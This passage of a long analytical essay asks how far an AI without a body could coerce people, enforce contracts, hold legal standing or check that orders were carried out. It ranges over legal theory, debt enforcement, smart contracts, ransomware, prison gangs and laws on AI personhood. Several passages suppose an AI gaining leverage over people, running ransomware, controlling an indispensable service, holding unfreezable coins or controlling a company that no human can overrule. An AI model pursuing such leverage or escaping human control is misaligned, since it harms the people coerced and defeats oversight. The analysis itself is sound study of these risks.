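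In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), the American legal economist Robert Hale applied similar reasoning to everyday buying and selling. He was answering the economist Thomas Nixon Carver, who thought that a government protecting property merely stops people from using force against owners. Hale objected that the law also stops people who use no violence, such as someone who quietly picks up another person's bag of peanuts. The owner can lift the prohibition, and a customer who pays him five cents is buying legal permission to eat the peanuts.

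Hale then turned to wages. Property law forbids a man without money to eat any of the existing food or to grow more on someone else's land, so he has to work for somebody who has money. Workers can push back by withholding their labour, which employers need. Hale concluded that each person's income depends on how much pressure he can put on others and how much of their pressure he can resist.

Many people would deny that a peanut seller coerces anyone, since a customer who walks away is no worse off than when he arrived. He is worse off only compared with a world in which he could take the peanuts without paying. Hale's description of what the law does to people who take things is correct whichever comparison is used. Hale also insisted that calling an act coercive does not condemn it. According to *Are Markets Coercive?*, an essay on the revival of his argument, progressive legal scholars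 and conservatives such as Sohrab Ahmari now both use that argument to indict capitalism.

In *Violence and the Word* (1986), the Yale law professor Robert Cover called the judge's word "a mandate for the deeds of others". The judge interprets a text, and other people lock the prisoner up. Most convicted Americans walk to prison quietly, and Cover thought this was because they know guards would otherwise drag them there. When Bobby Seale, a leader of the Black Panthers, kept speaking out at his 1969 trial in Chicago, the judge ordered marshals to bind and gag him.

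Cover used criminal cases because the force in them is easy to see. In a note, he said he would be prepared to argue that property law has a similarly violent base, although force is seldom immediately at issue when people buy and sell. His argument required only that officials are usually willing and able to use force when people care passionately about an outcome and are ready to act on it. This is more plausible than the claim that every purchase takes place under threat. The courier may never think about bailiffs, but a customer who keeps refusing to pay may eventually have to deal with them.

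The effect of a judge's sentence, like that of any other command, depends on who gives it. If a law student reads out the same words in a mock trial, nobody goes to prison.

### Hart's objection and Schauer's reply

The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that law cannot be just orders backed by threats. In *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), he imagines a gunman who tells his victim to hand over his money. The victim was obliged to hand it over, but we wouldn't say he had an obligation to. A swindler who slips away without paying his rent had an obligation to pay, even if he felt no pressure and ran no risk. People who accept a rule treat a breach of it as a reason for criticism or punishment, while the gunman's victim has only a danger to avoid.

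Contracts resemble the gunman's order even less. In an earlier chapter, *The Variety of Laws*, Hart points out that criminal law tells people what to do whether they wish to or not, while the law of contracts and wills gives them a way to do something they want to do. A will with too few witnesses has no legal effect, but the man who made it has not committed an offence. Hart rejected some jurists' view that this invalidity is a kind of punishment, because by the same reasoning the scoring rules of a game would punish every move that doesn't score.

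Hart still gave force a role. In his account, contracts create rights and duties "within the coercive framework of the law". He also granted that in a national legal system there might be little point in telling people their obligations if offenders generally went unpunished.

Frederick Schauer, an American legal scholar, thought Hart's followers had neglected this framework. In *The Ubiquity of Coercion*, the opening of his book *The Force of Law* (2015), he accepts that law can work without force, as when Finns wait for the signal at a deserted crossing. But he argues that philosophers can learn from what is typical of law as well as from what is essential to it, just as flight tells us a lot about birds even though some can't fly.

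Schauer also doubts that many people obey a law they disagree with just because it is the law, if they face no penalty for breaking it. Part of his evidence is tax noncompliance. *Coercion and the Law*, Yasmin Dawood's review of his book in the New Rambler Review, gives a noncompliance rate of about 50% for income that nobody withholds tax from or reports to the government. Dawood notes that this is awkward for Schauer too, because hiding income is a crime with serious penalties. She also points out that he counts rewards, and even locks on doors, as legal coercion, which makes it easier to find coercion everywhere.

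The US tax authority estimates that noncompliance is only about 1% for wages, where employers withhold the tax. The same law forbids hiding wages and hiding cash income. The main difference is that, with wages, the employer has already sent the government its share and reported the worker's earnings. A state can therefore collect a great deal of money without threatening most of the people who owe it, as long as it can get the firms that handle their money to cooperate.

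### An unpaid invoice

Suppose a sign-maker in Leeds charges a café owner £3,000 for new signs, and she doesn't pay. She runs the café under her own name. The table shows what the sign-maker can do under the law of England and Wales. Two government guides, *Enforce a judgment* and *What to do if you have a judgment*, describe most of the later steps.

| Step | Who acts | Powers | Where bodily force could appear |
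|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | The sign-maker | He can ask for payment and add interest | Nowhere, lawfully |
| Claim and judgment | Court staff, or a judge if she disputes the debt | They can order her to pay | Nowhere yet |
| Questioning | The court | It can order her to attend and give evidence about her finances | Arrest, if she stays away |
| Seizure of goods | An enforcement agent, or bailiff | He can take her goods and sell them at auction | Forced entry to the café, or arrest of anyone who obstructs him |
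| Freeze on her account | Her bank, on the court's order | It must freeze the money, and pay it over if the court so decides | Only if the bank refuses |

Business Debtline describes a small claim as a money claim for under £10,000 that is not too complex. The sign-maker can make one online, and he can ask for judgment without a hearing if the café owner doesn't reply in time. By this stage he may have done nothing but send emails, fill in web forms and pay a fee. The judgment normally goes on a public register for six years, which may make it harder for her to borrow. But the court will not enforce it unless he asks, and he has to pay another fee for each method of enforcement.

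If he doesn't know what she owns, he can have the court question her. A debtor who fails to attend can be in contempt of court, according to Shelter's *How a creditor can enforce a judgment*, and the court may fine her or issue a warrant for her arrest. This is the first point at which anyone could lawfully use physical force against her. The police would arrest her for ignoring the court, since owing £3,000 is not a crime.

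He can also send a bailiff, who asks for payment within seven days and then visits, with helpers if he wants them. Under the *Tribunals, Courts and Enforcement Act 2007*, the bailiff can take goods only on a highway or on premises he has power to enter. The Act's *General powers to use reasonable force* let him force his way in under certain conditions, for example to collect a criminal fine. For an ordinary debt like this one, he can't break into her home on a first visit, but he may force the door of her café. He has no general power to use force against her, but if she blocks his way, she commits an offence and the police can arrest her.

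The court can instead order her bank to freeze the money in her account. *Apply for a third party debt order* explains that the order covers only money in the account on the day the bank receives it, so the sign-maker does better if it arrives just after a busy weekend than just after she has paid her suppliers. He could go from sending his first reminder to receiving his £3,000 with everyone involved working at a desk.

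Banks obey these orders partly because they could be punished for refusing. In *Outcasting* (2011), the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro call such sequences enforcement chains. When a driver ignores a parking ticket, the law may require his employer to deduct the money from his wages. If the employer refuses, officials can fine the business or revoke its licence and, as a last resort, shut it down or jail its chief executive for contempt. A bank would lose far more by defying a court than by handing over a customer's £3,000, so the chain almost never gets that far.

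Force as a last resort doesn't guarantee payment either. Bailiffs can't take essential household items, and the goods they do take often sell at auction for a fraction of their original price. If the café owner has nothing worth taking, the sign-maker has paid the court's fees for nothing. A sensible trader would rather deal with people who will pay without being taken to court.

### Traders who police themselves

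Many traders have found ways to enforce contracts without physical force. The economic historian Avner Greif studied the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who worked around the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century and whose letters survived in a Cairo synagogue. They sent goods to agents in distant ports, who could easily have cheated them. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), Greif argued that the agents stayed honest because the merchants shared news and would all refuse to hire an agent who had cheated any one of them.

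Suppose an agent expects to earn 10 dinars a year from each of 20 merchants for five more years, and could steal 300 dinars from one of them. If only the victim stops hiring him, he loses 50 dinars in future income and comes out 250 ahead. If all 20 stop, he loses 1,000 and ends up 700 worse off. The merchants don't need a court to deter him, but they do need to hear about the theft and agree on who did it.

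Scholars dispute how far the Maghribi traders did without courts. Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argued in 2012 that the traders' letters show them using courts as well as informal pressure, and Greif rejected their reading. There is less doubt that modern private systems can call on courts. In *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), the legal scholar Lisa Bernstein described New York's diamond dealers, who sell stones on a handshake. Members of their club agree to take disputes to its arbitrators. A dealer who doesn't pay an award can lose his membership and his reputation in diamond exchanges abroad. If he still doesn't pay, the winner can ask a New York court to confirm the award, which then has the same legal force as any other judgment.

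Both groups knew who their members were, but online markets for illegal drugs have shown that sellers can build a reputation under a pseudonym. On Silk Road, which opened in 2011, buyers had little prospect of suing a dealer, so they relied on sellers' ratings. The site held each payment until the goods arrived. A digital-only AI could earn such a reputation in any trade that doesn't require it to handle the goods. But the site still depended on servers and on Ross Ulbricht, the man who ran it. In October 2013 the FBI arrested him in a San Francisco library, seized his open laptop and closed the site.

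Hathaway and Shapiro find that states also use exclusion against each other. They call it outcasting, which means denying a rule-breaker the benefits of cooperation and membership. The World Trade Organization has no police, but if a member breaks the trade rules and ignores a ruling against it, the organisation can authorise the injured country to put tariffs on the offender's goods. Hathaway and Shapiro use cases like this to argue that rules can count as law without physical force behind them.

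Hathaway and Shapiro acknowledge that outcasting works only where cooperation brings benefits, and that it favours powerful members. Opinio Juris' *Comment on Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro Outcasting* (2011) attributes its strength to states' dependence on one another, which makes exclusion harmful to them. Outcasting can also depend on force inside the countries that use it. Customs officers may seize the goods of an importer who doesn't pay a retaliatory tariff. In medieval Iceland, anyone could kill a full outlaw without penalty.

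People can enforce many promises without calling the police. Private enforcement works best among people who want to keep dealing with one another, and it does little to stop a cheat who can take enough in one deal to retire.

### Collateral and code

A lender can protect himself against this kind of cheat by holding something valuable until the borrower repays. A pawnbroker with a customer's watch in his safe doesn't need to find the customer or sue him. But he relies partly on the police to protect the safe from thieves. When the collateral is a house, the borrower normally keeps living in it, so the lender may need bailiffs to evict her if she defaults.

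Blockchains can hold collateral without a pawnbroker. A blockchain is a shared record of who owns which digital coins, kept by many computers that follow the same rules. A smart contract is a program on the blockchain that can hold coins and pay them out when certain conditions are met. For example, a borrower deposits coins worth $1,500 and takes out $1,000 in another digital currency. If the value of her deposit falls below, say, $1,250, the program lets anyone repay part of the loan and take some of her coins at a discount. This requires no judge or bailiff, and the program works the same way whether or not the borrower is human.

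Using a program to enforce promises comes closer to premise 3 than any other arrangement. An AI that controls some coins could borrow on the same terms as a person. But the loan has to be smaller than the deposit, so a borrower who starts without money can't get one. The program also can't detect whether a builder has finished a roof, so somebody has to report that, and the parties have to trust the report.

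People can also change the record. In June 2016 an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain, and moved about 3.6 million coins out of it. The code allowed the transfer, but a month later, without an order from any state, most of the people running Ethereum's computers switched to a new version of the record that let the investors recover their coins.

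States have had mixed success against such programs. In 2022 the US Treasury put sanctions on Tornado Cash, a set of smart contracts that mixes users' coins to make them harder to trace. The contracts kept running, and an American appeals court ruled in 2024 that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. But a Dutch court sent one of its developers to prison, and an American jury convicted another of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

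Officials have more control over the businesses that connect coins to the rest of the economy. Exchanges that turn coins into dollars have offices and bank accounts, and they can freeze a customer's coins when the police ask. Companies such as Tether and Circle, which issue digital tokens worth a dollar each, can freeze those tokens wherever they are on the record. An AI could keep coins that no company can freeze, but to pay a landlord or an electricity supplier it would usually have to go through someone who has to obey the law.

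Owning digital coins does not remove the danger of violence either. In January 2025, kidnappers in France took David Balland, a co-founder of a company that makes devices for storing digital coins, and cut off one of his fingers while demanding a ransom. Attackers could not do this to an AI that kept the access codes itself, but they could still take or unplug the computers it ran on if they could find them.

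### Threats over a network

Criminals can also coerce people at a distance without help from the state. Ransomware gangs break into an organisation's computers, make its files unreadable and demand payment to restore them. Many also copy the files and threaten to publish them. Victims usually don't know who the criminals are and never meet them. The US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network reported in December 2025 that banks and other firms had told it of 1,476 incidents in 2024, with payments of about $734 million, down from 1,512 incidents and $1.1 billion in 2023.

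The people who collected these large sums used no physical force, which shows that a threat doesn't require a body if the damage is digital. An AI able to break into the same systems could make the same threat. It would also struggle, as they do, to make victims believe its promises. In 2024 the American health insurer UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom after an attack on its payments business, and a second group then demanded more money for the same stolen data. When police took over the LockBit gang's servers that year, they found data belonging to victims who had already paid.

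A blackmailer who threatens to reveal a secret also risks the victim revealing it first. In 2019 Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, published emails in which a tabloid's owners discussed intimate photographs of him and pressed him to make a public statement in their favour. Publishing the emails left the owners with much less to threaten him with.

Ransomware gangs have had less success in forcing governments to change course. In April 2022 the Conti gang attacked Costa Rica's finance ministry, disrupting tax collection and customs. The gang demanded $10 million, then $20 million, and urged citizens to overthrow the government. The president declared a national emergency and refused to pay.

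Many ransomware gangs stay in business because their members live beyond the reach of police in the countries they attack. American prosecutors have named the Russian they accuse of running LockBit, but Russia doesn't extradite its citizens. Investigators sometimes find it easier to seize the money than to arrest the people. After Colonial Pipeline paid a ransom of 75 bitcoins in 2021, American investigators obtained the access code to one of the criminals' accounts and recovered about 64 of them.

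### Orders from prison

People often compare an AI on a server to gang leaders who run their businesses from a prison cell. These leaders can't go anywhere, and they send their orders through visitors and smuggled phones. In Southern California, the Mexican Mafia, a prison gang with only a few hundred members, collects a share of the profits of street gangs made up of thousands of people outside prison.

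The economist David Skarbek explains why they pay in *The Social Order of the Underworld* (2014). Drug dealers expect to go to jail sooner or later, and the gang can hurt them there. Suppose that a dealer has a probability $\pi$ of landing in a jail the gang controls, and that he would give up $L$ to avoid what it would do to him. It is worth paying a tax $t$ as long as

$$t < \pi L.$$

If a man would pay $20,000 to avoid a beating in jail and has a 60% chance of going there, the gang can charge him up to $12,000. An accountant who would pay the same to avoid a beating, but has a 1% chance of going to jail, would pay the gang no more than $200. The gang leader's message is the same in both cases, but the first man would pay sixty times as much because he is sixty times as likely to end up within the leader's reach.

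The political scientist Benjamin Lessing concludes in *Counterproductive Punishment* (2017) that when police arrest more people, $\pi$ goes up and prison gangs gain power over those still outside. In May 2006 jailed leaders of the PCC, a gang founded in the prisons of São Paulo state, set off riots in more than 70 prisons and attacks on police across the state. Buses stopped, shops closed and much of the city of São Paulo shut down for a day. The violence ended soon after officials met the gang's leader, though the state government denied making a deal. The PCC came much closer to strategic leverage than Conti did in Costa Rica.

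Fear of a beating is only part of the explanation. Lessing and Graham Denyer Willis analysed internal PCC records that the authorities had seized. They reported in 2019 that the gang gave its members drugs on credit and usually used nonviolent punishments for breaking its rules. It also helped members' families and protected members in prison. But a gang can offer protection in prison only because it has people there who can fight.

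The jailed leader is therefore a poor precedent for an AI without a body. He can't reach the street, but he has followers in jail, where the people on the street expect to end up. An AI might have a similar hold over people if it controlled a service they expected to need later, such as the only system that could process their pensions. It would keep this hold only while nobody else could run the service.

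### Whose claim the bailiff enforces

An AI could use several of these methods itself. It could trade under a pseudonym, borrow against coins or lock a company's files. It could not send a bailiff to the café in Leeds, because courts enforce claims only for people and organisations that the law recognises. A company that used an AI to run its accounts could still go to court in its own name.

With such a holder, the AI might find it surprisingly easy to use the state's force. If the sign-maker had let an AI chase his debts, it could have written the reminders, prepared the forms for him to approve and worked out which day to freeze the account. The bank and the bailiff would have acted in the same way, because neither checks whose idea it was to sue.

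But the claim would still have been his. If he had felt sorry for the café owner and dropped it, the AI could not have overruled him. If he had promised the AI half of the £3,000 and then kept it all, the AI could not have sued him in its own name. It could have refused to work for him again or threatened to tell his customers. And if it had hired someone to take the money from his till, he could have called the police.

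## Which acts does the law still require a person to perform in person?

An AI could have filled in the court forms for the sign-maker in Leeds, but the law would not have let it own the debt. People who say that a program "can't sign a contract" or "can't own a house" often confuse this legal obstacle with others, such as having no hand to hold a pen.

The law may require someone to be bodily present, to be a natural person (a human being, not a company), to prove their identity, or to sign by hand. Any of these four requirements can apply without the others. For example, under the Wills Act 1837, a man too weak to hold a pen can tell someone else to sign his will, but he has to be there when they do it. A British company's only director has to be human, but can do the job from abroad.

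### Presence and ink

Wills have some of the strictest rules of any document. In England and Wales, the person making a will must sign it, or acknowledge the signature, in front of two witnesses present at the same time. Each witness must then sign in that person's presence. The courts have not always required everyone to be in the same room. In 1781 a judge upheld a will whose witnesses had signed in a lawyer's office while the woman who made it watched through the window from her carriage.

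During the pandemic, the government let witnesses watch the signing of a will by live video. This temporary rule covered wills made between 31 January 2020 and 31 January 2024. Everyone still had to sign the same paper document by hand, so it had to go from one person to the next. Official guidance recommended video only as a last resort. A witness looking at a screen can't easily tell whether someone off camera is pressuring the person making the will. In May 2025 the Law Commission, which reviews the law for the government, recommended allowing electronic wills.

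More than 40 American states now have permanent laws that allow notarisation by live video. A notary is an official who checks the identity of a person signing a document, such as the deed to a house, and certifies the signature. State laws traditionally required the signer to go to the notary in person, but Virginia began allowing live video in 2012 and other states followed.

The model statute that many of these states follow still requires the signer to appear personally, but it counts a live video call as an appearance. In exchange, it requires stronger proof of identity. Unless the notary knows the signer or a credible witness vouches for them, the notary must use at least two kinds of identity check, such as analyzing the signer's passport and asking about their past addresses. The notary must also record the call, and normally keeps the recording for ten years.

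Handwriting is now the least important of the four. Under the US ESIGN Act of 2000, nobody can reject a signature on most commercial documents merely because it is electronic, but the Act excludes wills. In the English case *Neocleous v Rees* (2019), the judge held that the name and contact details at the foot of a solicitor's email counted as his signature on an agreement to sell land. Email software had added the footer automatically, but it still counted because the solicitor knew this and meant the footer to identify him as the sender.

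### Identity and natural persons

A bank has to identify its customers, but it doesn't have to meet them. The UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 require it to verify a customer's identity using a reliable, independent source, and an electronic check can count as one. American rules provide for customers who open an account without appearing in person.

When the customer is a company, the bank also has to look for the humans who own or control it. In both countries these normally include anyone who owns more than a quarter of the company. An American bank must also identify one individual with significant responsibility for running it. If a British bank can't find out who ultimately owns the company, it has to try to verify the identity of the senior person who manages it.

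Company law has the clearest requirement for a natural person, meaning a human being. The UK's Companies Act 2006 requires every company to have at least one human director, though another company can also serve as a director. Since November 2025, new directors have also had to verify their identity with Companies House, the official register. Delaware, where many of America's largest companies are registered, requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person. These directors can meet by conference call, and Delaware's statute treats those who can hear one another as present in person.

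### Governing by video and by proxy

Courts in Spain and the United States have been less willing to let politicians do their jobs remotely. The Spanish case concerned Carles Puigdemont, who went to Belgium in October 2017 after the Catalan parliament declared independence and the Spanish government removed him as Catalonia's president. Pro-independence parties kept their majority in the December election, and the parliament's speaker proposed him for president again. Police would have arrested him on his return to Spain, so his supporters considered letting him address the chamber by video link or having another member stand in for him.

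Three days before the vote, the constitutional court issued an interim order, Tribunal Constitucional's *Auto 5/2018, de 27 de enero de 2018* (2018), that ruled out both methods. It also barred him from taking office in person without a judge's permission while the arrest warrant was in force. The speaker postponed the session, and the parliament eventually elected Quim Torra instead.

In its final judgment, the Tribunal Constitucional (2019) accepted that neither Spain's constitution nor Catalonia's statute of autonomy expressly requires a candidate to attend, but it found the requirement implicit. The judges reasoned that members give their confidence to a person and not to a programme, so members need to see how he handles a debate. A broadcast might miss gestures and interruptions, and a candidate elsewhere might have help that he would not have in the chamber. The judges thought that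 even a perfect link would not be equivalent, because he might behave differently if he were there. They also thought his attendance had a symbolic purpose, since it showed him submitting to the will of the Catalan people. Better cameras would miss fewer gestures, but they would not affect the argument from symbolism.

Catalan legislators had meanwhile passed a law that let an absent candidate ask for the parliament's confidence in writing and let the Catalan government meet remotely as a matter of routine. The court struck down both provisions in a second judgment (Boletín Oficial del Estado, 2019). But it let ministers call meetings and send out minutes electronically, because those tasks involve no deliberation, and it did not rule out remote meetings in exceptional circumstances.

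The duty to attend was a serious obstacle for Puigdemont because the police could have arrested him under the warrant if he had gone to the chamber. In October 2026, the same court ruled by seven votes to five that an amnesty covers the independence leaders' misuse of public funds. According to La Voz de Galicia's *El Tribunal Constitucional abre la puerta a Puigdemont al amnistiar la malversación* (2026), a Supreme Court judge then lifted the national order for Puigdemont's arrest but had not yet applied the amnesty to him.

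The American dispute is about members of Congress who let someone else act for them. The US Constitution requires a majority of each chamber to be a quorum, the minimum needed to do business. In May 2020 the House of Representatives adopted a rule that let absent members name a colleague to vote for them and counted the absent members towards the quorum. In December 2022 the House passed a $1.7 trillion spending package with 226 members taking part by proxy, so fewer than half were physically present. The package included the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, which requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for pregnant employees.

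Texas sued and won in 2024. A three-judge appeals panel reversed that decision the following year, and Graves (2025) wrote for the majority that members did not have to be physically present. The full appeals court then took up the case and ruled for Texas, nine to eight, on 20 November 2026. According to National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Holds PWFA Was Unconstitutionally Enacted*, the majority relied on the constitution's wording, which lets a chamber compel absent members to attend, and on more than 230 years of practice. The dissenters replied that Congress has acted by unanimous consent without a majority on the floor since 1789. They also asked how Texas could challenge one part of the package while keeping money from another.

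The appeals court's order only stops the federal government from enforcing the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act against the state of Texas as an employer, though advocates quoted in WFTV's *Appeals court says federal law requiring accommodations for pregnant workers is unconstitutional* believe the decision invalidates the Act in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. The Supreme Court may still hear an appeal. The majority declined to decide whether members could count towards a quorum by video call, the method that the Spanish judges had rejected for Puigdemont.

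An AI would gain little even if both courts had ruled the other way. Voters had already elected Puigdemont and the absent representatives, and the judges were deciding how these members could use their seats.

### Software inside a company

American law already accepts that a program can make a contract. The ESIGN Act calls such a program an "electronic agent", and its contracts can be valid as long as its actions are legally attributable to the person they bind. For example, a shop's website can sell a kettle without any employee being involved, and the shop must then deliver it.

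Shawn Bayern, a law professor, argued in 2014 that software could get closer to having legal capacity of its own through a limited liability company (LLC), an American type of business that can own property, make contracts and sue. An LLC doesn't need a board of directors, and its owners, called members, can agree on almost any way of making decisions. Bayern reasoned that they could agree to follow a program's decisions. If all the members then left and the company legally survived, no human would have the right to overrule the program. The program would control the company, which is a legal person, although the program itself would not be one.

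Lynn LoPucki, another law professor, accepted most of this in *Algorithmic Entities* (2018) and considered it dangerous. He feared that criminals would use such companies, since prison can't deter a program. He also doubted that states would close the gap, because they compete for company registrations.

Critics focus on the step where the members leave. The lawyer Matthew Scherer argued that courts would not read the statutes as Bayern does. Delaware's statute is also a problem for Bayern's argument, because it dissolves an LLC that has no members unless someone takes over the membership, normally within 90 days. The argument does not appear to have reached a court.

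A company without humans would also struggle to do business. The US tax authority requires a company applying for a tax number to name an individual who controls it, and a bank would ask for such a person too. These requirements make the company Bayern describes much less useful, though they don't refute his reading of company law.

Several states have passed laws against treating AI as a legal person. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Sources disagree about the status of a Tennessee bill. The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending in late June, but AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor had signed it. The bill excludes AI from the state's definitions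 of "human being", "life" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

Some supporters of denying AI legal personhood worry less about AI gaining rights than about companies avoiding liability. Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood* reports that lawmakers and lawyers fear companies could blame a legally separate AI for harm it causes. If a delivery firm's software were a legal person with no assets, someone hurt by its mistake might win in court but collect nothing.

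The Regulatory Review objects that laws denying AI legal personhood are premature and close the question permanently. "Permanently" is too strong, because a later legislature can repeal them. But some of the bills do mix up legal personhood with consciousness. Personhood doesn't depend on consciousness, since companies are legal persons and aren't conscious, so a state could deny AI personhood without declaring what it can or can't feel.

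A law that only denies personhood to AI would not stop Bayern's company, because the company would be the legal person. Bills introduced in the Ohio Legislature and the Missouri House of Representatives would come closer to stopping it by barring AI systems from serving as officers, directors or managers of companies. The Regulatory Review listed both states' bills as pending in June 2026. Under either kind of law, a human manager could still ask an AI for advice and follow it.

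### Nuclear decisions

Governments have also promised to leave some decisions to humans. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the US government promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined it in a similar pledge that year. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

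These commitments require a human but set no rule about where the human has to be. An American president away from Washington can identify himself to military officers with a code from a card he carries, and they pass on his order as a coded message. The procedure depends on the office he holds and on proof of his identity.

The pledges are political, and outsiders have no reliable way to check how much software each country uses in its command systems. The American pledge covers informing a decision as well as carrying it out, which matters because a president might have only minutes to respond to a reported attack. Software that mistook a flock of birds for missiles could influence the president's choice without breaking any rule about who gives the order.

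### Buying a warehouse

Most of the law's requirements are much more ordinary. Suppose a woman in Bristol wants to set up a company to buy a small warehouse for £400,000 in cash, and lets an AI prepare the paperwork. She will be the only shareholder and director. The table lists the steps under English law, with rough times and legal fees.

| Step | What can happen online | Where a natural person is needed | Time | Cost |
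|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify her identity | She scans her passport and face with a phone | She has to do this herself | Minutes, if the scan works | Free |
| Register the company | The whole application | At least one director must be human and 16 or over | Usually a day | £100 |
| Open a bank account | The application and identity checks, at many banks | The bank verifies her as director and owner | A day to several weeks | Often free |
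| Agree to buy | Searches, negotiation and signing the contract | She authorises the purchase, and a solicitor checks her identity and the source of the money | Two to three months | A few thousand pounds in legal fees |
| Complete and register | Payment, tax return and land registration | The seller signs the transfer, normally with a witness | Payment in a day, registration in days to months | £9,500 in tax, plus a registration fee |

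The tax is nothing on the first £150,000, 2% on the next £100,000 and 5% on the remaining £150,000, which comes to £9,500.

The transfer is a deed, which has stricter rules than an ordinary contract. A seller who is an individual has to sign it in front of a witness. The Law Commission concluded in 2019 that the witness must be physically there, even if both sign electronically. The buyer needs to sign the deed only if her company makes promises in it, for example to maintain a shared road. So the seller and the witness may be the only people in the purchase who have to be in the same place.

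Any buyer would face much the same delays, so these rules do little to slow an AI in particular. It could compare warehouses, answer the solicitor's questions and draft every form. But it could not own the warehouse, hold the account in its own name or serve as the director. It would depend on the woman in Bristol for all three, even if it had an official title.

Regulators of professional work have reached a similar arrangement. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which supervises solicitors in England and Wales, authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to recover small debts. Named solicitors remain accountable for what the firm does.

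How much this protects anyone depends on the human. British directors have a legal duty to exercise independent judgment, so the woman may take the AI's advice but shouldn't sign whatever it produces. The law also places duties on a "shadow director", a person whose instructions the directors usually follow. A program can't owe these duties because it is not a person, so a court would have to hold her, or perhaps whoever runs the program, responsible.

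An AI with willing helpers would have little trouble finding a human to fill the post, since many adults could register a company for £100. But the rules do give the authorities a named person to question, fine or disqualify, and that person still has the power to sell the warehouse against the AI's advice.

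## Can someone who sees only messages check that an order was carried out?

If the woman in Bristol told the AI that her company now owned the warehouse, the AI could look up the entry at the Land Registry. If she said she had paid a roofer to mend a leak, it could ask for the invoice. But to find out whether the roof still leaked, it would have to rely on her, the roofer or a camera one of them had put up.

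Economists call this a principal-agent problem. The agent who carries out a task knows more about what happened than the principal who assigned it, and may want something different. Distance tends to make the problem worse. In Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience, for example, some subjects who took their orders by telephone claimed to be giving stronger electric shocks than they were.

### When it pays to lie

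Suppose an agent gains 100 by skipping a job and loses 500 if the principal finds out. If the principal finds out with probability $p$, skipping is worth $100 - 500p$ to the agent on average, so he does the job only if $p$ is at least 0.2. A principal whose checks always reveal the truth therefore has to check one job in five.

Now suppose that the agent can fake the evidence. Let $G$ be his gain from skipping the job, $L$ his loss if the principal catches him, $q$ the share of jobs the principal checks and $f$ the share of checks that a fake fools. The agent does the work only if

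$$q\,(1-f)\,L \ge G, \quad \text{or} \quad q \ge \frac{G}{(1-f)\,L}.$$

If fakes pass half the checks, the principal has to check 40% of jobs to deter cheating. If they pass more than 80%, the agent will do better by cheating even if the principal checks every job.

What a cheat loses when caught matters as much as the checks. An employer can dismiss him and a state can imprison him, but a freelancer who cheats an anonymous customer may lose only that customer's future business. If that business is worth 200 to him and checks still miss half of the fakes, the customer has to check every job to deter him.

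Large organisations also pass reports through several people. If three reporters in a chain each relay the facts accurately nine times in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three are accurate only $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of the time. Honest mistakes vary in direction, but reporters who all want to please the same boss distort the facts in the same direction, so the error grows with each report.

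### The harvest of 1958

Local officials in China competed to report record harvests during the Great Leap Forward, the rapid industrialisation campaign that Mao Zedong launched in 1958. *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations* (Fan, Xiong and Zhou, 2016) describes a commune in Henan that claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes per hectare in June. By September, officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tonnes of rice per hectare, roughly sixty times the average yield in China today. The provinces listed in the paper overstated their harvests by between 13% and 308%.

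The national figure for 1958 was 88% too high, according to He and Wu (2025) in *The Shadow Cost of State Violence*. Smaller lies at each level of government could have produced an error that large. If five levels, from the village up to the province, had each added 13.5% to the figure they received, the total would have been 88% too high.

The state set its demands for grain by the reported harvest, so officials who had reported grain that did not exist then had to deliver it. They accused farmers of hiding grain and ransacked their homes. In 1959 the harvest fell by 15%, but China exported more grain than in any other year of the 1950s or 1960s. It also sowed about 10% less land, because Mao and his colleagues were worried about what to do with the supposed surplus. Estimates of the deaths in the famine that followed range from about 16 million to more than 30 million.

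The leaders knew that officials were exaggerating. In November 1958 the vice premier in charge of agriculture allowed for this when he told Mao to expect a harvest of 425 million tonnes, or 375 million at worst. The actual harvest was 200 million. His suspicion did not help much because he had no independent way to judge how large the lies were. The state had closed the private grain markets, so the leaders could not detect a shortage from rising prices. Newspapers printed the claimed records, and local officials staged the leaders' inspection tours. The head of the national statistics bureau advised provincial statisticians to report whatever pleased their provincial leaders, but to keep the real figures in case Beijing asked for them.

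Fan and his co-authors used grain transfers to try to work out who knew about the famine. The central government decided how much grain to take from each province, and provincial officials decided how much to give back to hungry villages. As early as 1959, officials in the worst-hit provinces were giving more back. The central government did not take less from those provinces until 1961, although it had taken less when floods ruined harvests in 1954. The researchers conclude that provincial officials knew about the famine and the central government largely did not. Late in 1960, Mao asked his security guards to visit their home villages and tell him what they saw. Liu Shaoqi, the party's second-ranking leader, spent two months in his home province early in 1961, and the government then reversed most of its policies.

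A ruler who knew about the famine and didn't care might have moved grain in the same way. The historian Frank Dikötter argues in *Mao's Great Leap to Famine* that Mao received many reports of the horror and pushed for more grain anyway. He quotes Mao telling a meeting in March 1959 that it was better to let half the people die so that the other half could eat their fill, though other scholars think Mao was talking about cutting the number of industrial projects. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-61*, by Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared, offers a third explanation, that central planners could not easily collect new information or respond to it. Historians disagree about how much of the delay was due to ignorance, but they agree that the harvest reports were wildly false.

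### Fear makes reports worse

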